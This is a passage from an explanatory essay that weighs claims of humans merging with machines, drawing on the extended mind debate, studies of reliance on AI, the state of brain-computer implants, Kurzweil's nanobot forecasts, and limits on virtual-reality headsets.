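This oddly implies that the people who come closest to merging with an assistant are those who use it least carefully. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a hypothetical man, Theodore, who always has an AI moral adviser with him and accepts its advice without hesitation. On the extended mind thesis, one could argue that Theodore himself is reasoning whenever the adviser reasons, but one could argue just as well that he has stopped reasoning about morality.

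Other philosophers have proposed a category between tool and mind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" for work that is partly intended by a person and partly contributed by the AI. The term describes drafting a letter with a chatbot well, but the person and the AI remain distinct in that collaboration.

### Whether a tool can be part of the mind

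The main objection is that depending on something does not make it part of you. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles.

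Adams and Aizawa argue that whether an object thinks depends on what happens inside it. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook fails this test because its meaning comes only from the conventions of written English. They add that human memory shows patterns that notebooks do not, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list.

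Clark replies by imagining Martians who store memories as pictures of printed words. The words get their meaning from convention, but few people would deny that the Martians remember things. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, rejects the charge of a fallacy. In her view, examining coupling is the right way to find where a thinking system ends, so the critics assume what they need to prove. She also argues that if memory had to follow the laws of human memory, an animal whose memory worked differently might not count as having a memory.

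*Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a blog post replying to Clark, separates two questions that this debate tends to mix. Close coupling may show that the notebook belongs to Otto's system rather than someone else's, but it does not show whether the notebook is a thinking part of that system or a tool. Philosophers would need an agreed account of what thinking is to answer the second question, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology does not have one.

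Around 2010, Adams and Aizawa supported their view by pointing out that brains could handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics could not. AI systems now do all three, so it is harder to argue that no device does anything like thinking. But this hardly helps the merger claim, because an assistant that thinks is less like a notebook and more like another person. Clark and Chalmers accept that one partner in an unusually close couple could store some of the other's beliefs, but the two partners would still be easy to tell apart.

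### Musk's cyborgs and Altman's merge

Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, reaches a similar conclusion without a philosophical argument. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he describes a limbic system that supplies desires, a cortex that works out how to satisfy them, and a "tertiary" layer made up of phones and computers. He tells Fridman, "you're actually already a cyborg." He thinks having to type or speak holds people back, since he says their output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. Neuralink's long-term goal is to speed up the connection between people and their devices.

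Musk's claim that people are already cyborgs is in tension with the importance he places on a faster link to their devices. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman named Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and conclude that she still has her beliefs. If they are right, slow typing does not stop a phone from being part of the mind, and a faster link is only a convenience. But if speed matters as much as Musk thinks, people have not merged with their phones yet. He could reply that merging comes in degrees, but then his claim that people are already cyborgs would mean only that they have merged very slightly.

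In his widely read essay *The Merge* (2017), OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He believed the process had begun a few years earlier and was hard to notice because it was gradual. As evidence, he said that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think.

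These are examples of influence, which advertisers and newspapers had long before smartphones. Altman also wrote that he found it hard to resist the algorithms and had to make a real effort to overcome his addiction to the internet, so he could still tell them apart from himself. His definition of a merge is also very broad, covering both electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

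Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that the merge had not started and was not the same as the singularity. Altman's merge is about human intelligence speeding up, which assumes that people will advance along with the machines. Altman has since backed a more literal merge. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reports that his start-up, Merge Labs, will develop brain-computer interfaces in competition with Neuralink.

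### How much people rely on digital aids

People have taken up AI quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. By late 2025, 21% of American workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. But about four in five workers still did not report using AI for any of their work, so few people could depend on an assistant as Otto depends on his notebook.

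Psychologists have tested separately whether people think differently without their devices, because frequent use alone does not show this. The best-known claim, about search engines, comes from Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, who reported in 2011 that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. Parts of that work have repeatedly failed to replicate, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project, a large effort to repeat prominent experiments. Margondai and colleagues therefore mention it only as history, not as evidence.

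The evidence on navigation is somewhat better. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Heavier use was also associated with a steeper decline over three years. But the first result comes from only 50 drivers and the second from 13 who were retested, and none were randomly assigned to use or avoid satellite navigation.

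People can use generative AI to compose arguments as well as to store facts, so its effects might be larger. In the most publicized experiment, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in 2025 recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. The more help people had, the weaker the connectivity between regions of their brains. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model (15 of 18 people, if the three groups were equal in size) could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. The study was a preprint, and in a 2026 critique Kohrs and colleagues found problems in how the team had analyzed and reported its data.

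Two other studies from 2025 have similar findings but cannot show cause and effect. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office and professional workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the youngest. Both patterns could arise because people less inclined to think critically rely more on AI.

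One study measured doctors' performance at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopy. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the change, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterward. However, the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths doctors find. The number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

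Most evidence on earlier technologies suggests that they did not weaken people's mental abilities. A 2025 analysis by Jared Benge and Michael Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people stop using computers when their minds begin to fail. Two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. These findings don't rule out harm from generative AI, which can work out what to calculate, a step that a calculator leaves to the student.

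### Dependence without confusion

Even strong evidence of lost skill would not show that a device had become part of the mind. A person who walks on crutches for months loses muscle, but that does not make the crutches part of the body. Clark and Chalmers say that a person's abilities drop when an external part of the mind is removed, as they would if part of the brain were removed, but abilities also drop when someone loses an ordinary tool.

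The essay experiment also included a question about how far participants felt the essay was their own. The people who had used the language model reported the least ownership of the three groups. This question bears more directly on the merger claim, because people who experienced the model as part of themselves should have felt that its sentences were theirs. The result counts against a merger, although the study is too weak to settle the matter.

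In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers illustrate a literal merger by quoting Maureen McHugh's 1992 novel *China Mountain Zhang*. Its narrator connects to a computer system and can then call up information without plugging in. He asks how he can know "what is system and what is Zhang". Kurzweil predicts the same uncertainty for people with computers in their brains. Someone who looks up a phone number today has no such doubt, because looking it up is a separate act from remembering it.

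The extended mind thesis could be true even if Kurzweil's claim of "no distinction" between human and machine is false. Otto's beliefs may extend into his notebook, but he can still put it down and point to it. People have already merged with their devices only if "no distinction" means that people and devices work closely together, and in that sense people merged with pen and paper long ago. Kurzweil's claim would be true as worded only if people received information without noticeably looking it up, which would probably require a direct connection to the brain.

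## Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil expects brains to connect directly to computers in the 2030s, through robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream. Today's brain-computer interfaces mostly use electrodes. By October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received a brain implant of this kind in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). With these devices, some people with paralysis can speak or use a computer again.

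### What the nanobots would have to do

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that people will connect their brains to cloud computing through the upper levels of the neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles language, planning and much of perception. The cloud would give them extra "layers of virtual neurons". He still expects the robots to reach the neocortex through the capillaries, the brain's narrowest blood vessels, according to DT Next's review of the book, *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?*. Miles reports in *Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil also expects people to receive emails and photos directly in their brains, so the robots would have to send signals to neurons as well as read signals from them.

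Kurzweil's descriptions of the robots' size vary. In 2001 he compared them to blood cells, which are about 8 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) across. Miles describes robots made from strands of DNA, and PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes Kurzweil on "robots the size of molecules". Simple DNA devices exist. In 2018, Chinese and American researchers used folded sheets of DNA to carry a clotting enzyme to tumors in mice, where the sheets opened and exposed it. But nobody knows how to fit an amplifier, a transmitter and a power supply into a device a tenth of a micrometer across, which has about 1/500,000 of the volume of one 8 micrometers across.

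Power is a problem even at the larger size. The brain gives off about 20 watts of heat. If it could safely shed one more watt, each of a billion robots could use only a billionth of a watt. The amplifiers in current implants use a few millionths of a watt per channel, so a billion of them would give off several kilowatts.

Robots of that size would also struggle to communicate. An antenna much smaller than a signal's wavelength transmits very poorly, and a Bluetooth signal has a wavelength of about 2 centimeters in brain tissue, more than 2,000 times the width of a blood cell. Ultrasound works better for small devices. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to power a sensor on a rat's nerve and to read the sensor's signals. They called the sensor "neural dust", but it was about 3 millimeters long, hundreds of times the width of a capillary.

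Most neurons lie within a few hundredths of a millimeter of a capillary, so robots might be able to detect some of them from inside the blood vessels. But capillaries are so narrow that blood cells pass through them in single file. A billion robots placed end to end would take up about 1% of the brain's roughly 600 kilometers of capillaries. Sixteen billion, one for each neuron in the neocortex, would take up about a fifth and probably obstruct the blood. To avoid this, the robots would have to cross the capillary walls, which are joined tightly enough to keep most large molecules out of the brain.

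In 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported attaching tiny light-powered devices to immune cells and injecting them into mice. The cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier into an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light made the devices stimulate nearby neurons. This is closer to Kurzweil's idea than the other experiments are, but the devices did not record neurons or exchange data with a computer. The immune cells also went to the inflammation, whereas Kurzweil's robots would have to spread through a healthy neocortex.

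Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, would avoid the bloodstream. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company wants users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. In September, Subsense was still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice, and the cap it displayed was a nonfunctional mock-up. Even if the device works, Subsense would have to show that the particles can stay in a healthy brain for years without causing clots or an immune reaction, or that doctors can remove them.

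The closest thing that doctors have tried in people is the Stentrode, a mesh tube with electrodes made by the American company Synchron. A doctor guides it through the jugular vein into a vein over the part of the brain that controls movement. The Stentrode shows that devices can reach the brain through a blood vessel, but it is a single object in a large vein, connected by a wire to its electronics.

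### From electrode to intention

A neuron signals with electrical pulses, or spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimeter can pick up the spikes of individual neurons. A chip amplifies the signal and counts the spikes in short intervals. Software called a decoder then uses the counts to estimate what the person is trying to do. To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to attempt known movements, such as moving a hand toward a target on a screen, and record how each neuron responds.

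If a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest and 30 times a second when a person tries to move right, then in a twentieth of a second it produces an average of 0.5 spikes at rest and 1.5 during the attempt. Spikes come irregularly, so the decoder often cannot tell the two apart. A hundred such neurons produce an average of 50 spikes at rest and 150 during the attempt, with a typical random variation of only 7 and 12, so the decoder is almost never wrong. Adding another thousand such neurons would hardly improve its accuracy. Extra neurons help mainly when they carry different information, such as the movements of separate fingers.

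To decode speech, a neural network converts brain activity into probable speech sounds, and a language model then chooses the most likely words. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model, which can use patterns in English to correct misread sounds, as a phone's keyboard corrects typing errors.

Electrodes farther from the neurons do less damage but pick up less detail. An electrode on the surface of the brain records the combined activity of thousands of neurons, and sensors outside the head receive an even weaker signal because it passes through bone and skin. Ultrasound can instead measure blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, by bouncing sound waves off moving red blood cells. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so even a perfectly sharp ultrasound image could not track individual spikes.

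### The main devices in late 2026

| Company and device | Position of the sensors | Channels | People so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads inside the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Pivotal US trial approved |
| Synchron Stentrode | Vein over the motor cortex | 16 in the first generation, fewer in the second | 10 with the first generation | Second-generation trial paused |
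| Paradromics Connexus | Inside the cortex | More than 400 | First in June 2026, 10 planned | Early trial |
| Precision Neuroscience Layer 7 | Film on the brain's surface | 1,024 per film | More than 110 temporary procedures | US clearance for up to 30 days |
| Neuracle NEO | Membrane around the brain | 8 | Dozens | On sale in China |
| Merge Labs and Bridge Neurotech | Ultrasound | No electrodes | Early human research | No product |

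Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, may be eligible. The FDA has approved only the trial, and the implant remains experimental.

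Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, lost control of his cursor in 2024 when several threads slipped out of his brain weeks after surgery. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made changes. Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious adverse events.

In November, Synchron paused enrollment in the trial of its second-generation device because the wire that carries signals out of the implant did not perform properly, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). The company says it has found no safety problem and that the pause was its own decision. Its safety record is good so far but limited. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that six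 participants in an earlier trial went a year without any serious brain or blood-vessel complication linked to the device, and that doctors took a median of 20 minutes to put the device in place.

One of Synchron's first ten recipients has used the implant for more than five years. But Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) notes that the electrodes have to record through the wall of a vein and can be placed only where there are suitable veins. Better AI decoders cannot easily make up for signals the electrodes don't pick up.

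Precision Neuroscience has the most patients, but it leaves its electrodes in place only temporarily. When the FDA cleared its electrode film in 2025, the company had tested it mostly for short periods during brain operations, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Precision Neuroscience’s minimally invasive brain-computer interface implant*. The company has since passed 110 procedures at 18 hospitals (Precision Neuroscience, 2026). It has also recorded from 4,096 electrodes, the equivalent of four films.

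The first device to reach the market has the fewest channels. In March 2026, China approved NEO for routine use in people with spinal cord injuries (Dhawan, 2026, *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*). Its eight sensors sit outside the brain and control an air-powered glove that lets users grasp a cup. Every trial participant's grip improved to some degree, according to *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. A useful medical device may need only a few reliable signals, so commercial success does not necessarily bring the technology closer to merging human life with the digital world.

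Companies using ultrasound hope to reach healthy people, who have little reason to accept brain surgery. Merge Labs, Altman's start-up, has raised $252 million but has not said what it will sell. Bridge Neurotech is enrolling participants in its first human study, according to a joint statement with Butterfly Network. Merge Labs and Bridge Neurotech both grew out of a nonprofit whose researchers used ultrasound to detect hearing-related brain signals in patients with brain injuries.

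### How fast people can speak and type

The fastest results come from academic trials with one participant each. In 2021, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford asked a paralyzed man to imagine writing letters by hand. In 2023, Willett's team decoded attempted speech from a woman with ALS, and Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco, did the same for a woman who had survived a stroke. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported on Casey Harrell, a man with ALS.

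| Trial | What the participant attempted | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2021 | Handwriting | About 18 | 6% of characters |
| Stanford, 2023 | Speech, from 125,000 possible words | 62 | 24% of words |
| UCSF, 2023 | Silent speech, from about 1,000 possible words | 78 | 25% of words |
| UC Davis, 2024 | Speech, from 125,000 possible words | About 32 | 2.5% of words |

People usually talk at about 150 words per minute, so the fastest of these systems reached half that rate, but it got one word in four wrong. Harrell's system was less than half as fast as that one but accurate enough for ordinary conversation. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch.

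Neuralink's participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each linked to a letter. That figure comes from the company and describes the best performance, so it isn't comparable with an average from a published trial.

Companies are now trying to turn such results into products that need no cable. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with a motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company quotes two of her replies that the system decoded without a mistake, but two are too few to establish an error rate. She can still speak a little, which may give the decoder a clearer signal than it would get from someone who cannot move their mouth. However, Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into* reports that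 the system also worked when she only imagined speaking.

Decoding imagined speech brings the technology closer to reading thoughts, which makes it harder to separate the words a user wants to send from other words. Paradromics' founder, Matt Angle, says the implant can detect words when the woman only listens to them. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a decoder may also pick up words that a person is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. The user therefore has to confirm which words to send, which takes time no matter how many electrodes the implant has.

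### Sending signals into the brain

Devices that send signals into the nervous system are much older than the speech decoders. Surgeons have fitted about a million cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with around twenty electrodes. The brain learns to interpret the crude signal as speech. This is encouraging for Kurzweil's predictions because it shows that an interface does not have to reproduce natural nerve activity exactly.

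Stimulating the brain itself has restored simpler sensations. In 2021, a team at the University of Pittsburgh connected sensors on a robotic arm to electrodes in the touch area of a paralyzed man's brain. When he could feel the arm's grip, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 20 seconds to 10. The same year, Spanish researchers placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman, who then saw points of light and could recognize some letters and simple shapes.

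A chip in the retina has worked better for partial sight. In a 2025 trial of one such implant, 26 of the 32 people retested after a year could read noticeably more of an eye chart. But the chip depends on a healthy optic nerve and visual cortex. Stimulation can also treat disease. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, helps the patient recover movement and lets them control a computer.

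All these devices supply sensations or adjust activity that the brain already produces, whereas Kurzweil's version would have to add new thoughts. An electrode stimulates whatever neurons are nearby, and researchers do not know which pattern of activity would represent a legal argument, for example. The pattern probably differs from person to person.

Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill either. Copying a pianist's brain activity would not make someone else a pianist, because that activity fits the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of practice. Stimulation might still speed up learning, and Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge could be easier to transfer.

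### Extrapolating to 2045

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Denser silicon probes have probably shortened that doubling time since. Implants in people now have about a thousand channels. Counting each channel as one neuron overestimates how many neurons electrodes on the surface of the brain can record individually, and gives only a rough estimate for electrodes inside it.

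The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, but a link to a computer might not need to reach them all. A bundle of about 200 million fibers helps the two halves of the brain work as one mind, so 200 million is a more reasonable target for merging a brain with a computer. Going from n neurons today to a target of M takes log2(M/n) doublings. With n = 1,000, that is 17.6 doublings for 200 million and 23.9 for 16 billion.

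| Doubling time | Neurons recorded in 2045 | Year of 200 million | Year of 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 6,000 | 2156 | 2203 |
| 5 years | 14,000 | 2114 | 2146 |
| 2 years | 720,000 | 2061 | 2074 |
| 1 year | 520 million | 2044 | 2050 |

If the historical trend continues, an implant in 2045 would record fewer than one in two million of the neocortex's neurons. To reach 200 million by then, the number of neurons recorded would have to double every thirteen months, about seven times as fast as in the past. This projection covers only recording. Writing to as many neurons would be harder, because the device would have to stimulate each one without disturbing its neighbors.

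Optical methods give a more hopeful starting point. In 2021, researchers at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. Doubling that number every 21 months would bring it to 16 billion by 2045. But the mouse's neurons carried an added gene that made them light up when active, and the researchers imaged them through a window in the skull. The microscope took about two images a second, too few to catch individual spikes. Such microscopes can image no more than about a millimeter into tissue, and much of the human cortex lies in deep folds.

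The BRAIN Initiative, a large American research program, also once aimed for a million neurons. Benjamin Rapoport, a co-founder of Precision Neuroscience, argues that companies can approach whole-brain coverage by pooling data instead of building one huge device. His company has combined recordings from 87,342 electrodes in 70 patients into one atlas, which could make decoders easier to train for new patients. The atlas would not help much to merge a person with a computer, though, because data from other people's brains cannot transmit that person's thoughts.

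### Ten bits per second

More channels may not help as much as Kurzweil and Musk expect. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated how fast people convey information through their behavior. Their method counts only choices that affect the result. A typist's rate, for example, depends on the number of characters per second and how unpredictable each one is, but not on how hard the typist presses the keys. They estimated around 10 bits per second for typing, games and memory feats alike.

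Jiang uses a Rubik's cube to explain this low figure. An expert makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, and trained reflexes, the fingers and the cube itself do the rest. A faster connection could carry out those decisions sooner, but it would not help the expert make them any faster.

Implants are already close to this rate. Neuralink reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits per second, that several participants have reached this range, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. English carries roughly one bit per letter because context makes many letters predictable. At five letters per word, speech at 62 words per minute conveys about 5 bits per second before accounting for errors, and normal conversation conveys about 12.

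Neuralink's implant collects far more data than its user conveys. Its 1,024 channels, sampled 20,000 times a second with 10 bits per sample, produce about 200 million bits per second. That is 20 million times as much as the user conveys, so the amount of raw data doesn't limit the user. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call.

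The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the brain works at far more than 10 bits per second, because the estimate leaves out unconscious control, such as the constant adjustments that keep a person upright. Their objection matters more for controlling a robotic body, which could use thousands of signals at once, than for Musk's hope of communicating ideas to an AI faster. Another objection is that every measurement so far has relied on a natural body and an existing task. People might form thoughts faster than they can express them, and Jiang agrees that only experiments can settle this.

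The estimate is also a weaker objection to Kurzweil's idea than to Musk's. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he describes people shifting their awareness between the brain and the cloud, with thoughts that appear without typing. That would require artificial and biological neurons to exchange large amounts of data, as neurons within a brain do, and the 10-bit limit applies to behavior rather than to such exchanges. But nobody has shown that artificial neurons in the cloud would become part of a person's thinking. If they did not, the user would only have a fast connection to a separate AI.

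People can already get a lot from a separate AI by sending it 10 bits per second. A single sentence can start a long programming project because the AI supplies the knowledge and does the work. As AI improves, the benefit of sending it instructions faster may shrink, which would give most healthy people less reason to accept an implant.

### What could beat the trend

When some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out, Neuralink restored his control of the cursor by changing the algorithm that read the remaining signals. Stronger AI should likewise extract more from the electrodes patients already have, and could soon bring speech decoders near the speed of conversation. That would help patients greatly but bring a merger with the digital world only slightly closer.

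A larger jump would need a new way to reach neurons. Every wire pushed into the brain displaces some tissue, which limits how many a person can have. In November, Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) described a method that would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device outside the tissue would read them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. Each added neuron could form many connections, so the number of connections might rise much faster than the number of wires. But a patent does not show that the method works, and the new neurons would have to form useful connections rather than harmful ones.

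AI-led research is the best reason to distrust the extrapolation. The trend reflects what human scientists achieved with modest budgets, and AI that surpasses them might find a design they would have taken a century to reach. It could search for materials, simulate how tissue reacts and analyze recordings far faster than people do. A sevenfold speedup over two decades is a lot to expect, but it isn't absurd if AI takes over most research before 2030.

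Tests in living brains would still take time, because researchers have to wait for tissue to heal and follow patients for years to catch complications that develop slowly. Faster regulatory review can save only part of this time. Dhawan reports that China reviewed innovative devices in an average of 180 days in 2024, compared with just over 300 days at best under the comparable American procedure. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first human implant to permission for a pivotal trial, even though researchers had already tested the device's basic principle in people for two decades.

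If AI produced a workable nanobot design in 2030, and animal studies and human trials took ten years, the first healthy users would receive the nanobots around 2040. Some people could then meet Kurzweil's date of 2045. His prediction for the 2030s would require either much shorter trials or volunteers willing to put billions of barely tested robots into their brains.

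## Virtual worlds and generated media that pass for real

A simulated place could pass for a physical one without any implant if external devices fooled the senses well enough. Virtual reality (VR) headsets are still far from doing that. AI-generated pictures, voices and conversation have advanced much faster, and in short tests on a screen people often cannot tell them from real ones.

### Forecasts of life in virtual reality

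Kurzweil's *The Human Machine Merger* (2001) is the transcript of a talk he gave to computer-graphics specialists in July 2000. He argued that people would spend most of their time in virtual reality in the twenty-first century. He predicted that by 2009, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and visiting a website would mean entering a shared virtual place where people could see and hear one another but not touch. By 2030, nanobots beside the nerve fibers would supply input to every sense and add emotional reactions. By 2040, most human thinking would be non-biological. He expected machine thinking to overtake biological thinking, a point "some people call" the singularity, in the 2020s or around 2030, well before the 2045 date he later made famous.

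The 2009 step did not happen, and his VR predictions for 2019 also failed. In 2022, however, many technology experts still thought something similar could arrive by 2040.

*The Metaverse in 2040* (Anderson and Rainie, 2022) reports the results of a canvassing by the Pew Research Center and Elon University. "Metaverse" here means networked spaces in virtual reality or in augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real world. Respondents had to say whether by 2040 the metaverse would be a "truly fully-immersive, well-functioning aspect of daily life" for at least half a billion people. Of the 624 respondents, 54% said yes and 46% said no.

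The optimists expected the profit motive to drive investment and far more people to find immersive spaces useful every day, and they thought the technology was achievable within eighteen years. They also listed attractive uses such as remote surgery and travel to distant places, and thought the pandemic had given the technology a lasting boost. That last reason has held up poorly, since headset sales peaked in 2021 and then fell every year.

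The doubters thought that most people would see no daily use for full immersion, that the equipment would still be awkward in 2040, and that people prefer the physical world. Some expected fear of surveillance to put people off, and others pointed to harassment and addiction. Pew Research Center (2022) quoted the technology consultant Jerry Michalski, who compared the metaverse to 3D television, and Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts, who noted that no immersive world had grown beyond a million or so users.

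Jon Radoff, who runs a metaverse company, answered yes because he counted popular online games, which he said already mattered to several billion people. He and Zuckerman could therefore expect the same things of 2040 and still give opposite answers. Louis Rosenberg, who built an early augmented-reality system for the US Air Force, expected people to keep using full VR only for short periods and augmented-reality glasses to replace phones by 2035.

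The 54% describes only the 624 people who responded and should not be treated as a poll result. According to Elon University (2022), the organizers invited more than 10,000 people, so only about 6% took part. A random sample of 624 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance in sampling, not for the choice of whom to invite or the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. If believers in the metaverse were twice as likely to answer as doubters, they would make up 54% of respondents even if they were only 37% of those invited.

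A later Elon University study of how AI will change life by 2040 included a poll as well as another canvassing. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Ipsos polled 1,021 Americans in October 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. *Research methodologies* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes the panel as probability-based, which means that Ipsos chooses at random whom to approach. Asked about AI's effect on daily life, 29% of Americans expected more harm than good, 17% more good than harm and 31% an equal mix, while 23% did not know.

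*They say we will have to rethink what it means to be* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024) covers the separate canvassing of 328 experts, 251 of whom answered multiple-choice questions. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy, elections and basic human rights by 2040, and more than half expected the reverse for healthcare and transport.

The statements about merging with machines come from essays by 166 of the experts, not from either set of figures. Dennis Bushnell, chief scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote that people might evolve "possibly toward becoming cyborgs", and Jaak Tepandi, an Estonian computer scientist, listed an emerging "Human/AI symbiosis" among his expectations for 2040. The Imagining the Digital Future Center published both in a chapter that also includes several forecasts that humanity may be extinct by then. In another essay,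 which the center placed among those on gains and losses, the media researcher Walid Al-Saqaf calls the merging of thought with computers a possible game-changer, but only "if realized". Nobody counted how many of the 328 expected a merger, so the essays are evidence only that some informed people take the idea seriously.

### What it would take to fool the eye

Of all the senses, manufacturers have worked hardest on sight. Sharpness is usually measured in pixels per degree, the number of pixels across one degree of the view. A thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees. Engineers long treated 60 pixels per degree as the limit of human vision. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, tested this with a display that slid toward and away from the viewer, which let them change the resolution smoothly. They found that people could detect improvements up to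 94 pixels per degree in black and white, 89 in red and green, and 53 in yellow and violet.

Headsets fall short of the human eye in sharpness and three other properties. The prototypes in the table are all from Meta, which showed the sharpest one and the one with the widest field of view in 2025, and the brightest in 2022.

| Property | Human eye | Headsets on sale | Laboratory prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
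| Sharpness | 94 pixels per degree | About 25 (Quest 3) to 51 at the center (Varjo XR-4) | 90 |
| Field of view | About 200° by 130° with both eyes | 110° by 96° (Quest 3) | 180° by 120° |
| Brightness | Copes with white paper in sunlight, nearly 30,000 nits | Typically around 100 nits | 20,000 nits |
| Focus | Changes with distance | Fixed at one distance | Follows the eyes |

Headsets are getting steadily sharper. According to UploadVR's *Cambridge Meta researchers prove retinal resolution far higher than 60 PPD*, the first Oculus development kit, released in 2013, displayed 6 pixels per degree, and a person whose eyesight was that coarse would be legally blind. The VR Glasses that Meta (2026) announced in September, which go on sale in 2027, reach 37 pixels per degree and weigh about 100 grams. Resolution has therefore doubled roughly every five years, and at that rate headsets would reach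 94 pixels per degree in the mid-2030s.

Part of this gain comes from a narrower field of view. Popular Science's *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* reports that people who tried the glasses estimated the field at about 70° by 66°, much narrower than the Quest 3's. That works out to about 6 million pixels per eye. Full sharpness across everything one eye can see, about 160° by 130°, would take around 180 million. A headset that tracks the eyes can save computing power by drawing fine detail only where the wearer looks, but its screen still needs fine pixels wherever the wearer might look next. Meta's prototypes also involve trade-offs. The one with 90 pixels per degree shows a window only 33° wide, and the brightest is so heavy that users hold it up by handles.

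Brightness matters less indoors, because a white wall in an ordinary room reflects about as much light as a headset emits. Focus is a problem at close range. When someone looks at a real cup nearby, their eyes turn inward and the lenses refocus. A headset can make the eyes turn inward, but its image stays at one optical distance, so the two cues conflict and the eyes tire.

A headset with all four properties is physically possible and would be a remarkable product if released in the mid-2030s, but its wearer would still feel it on their face.

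### Sound, touch, smell and balance

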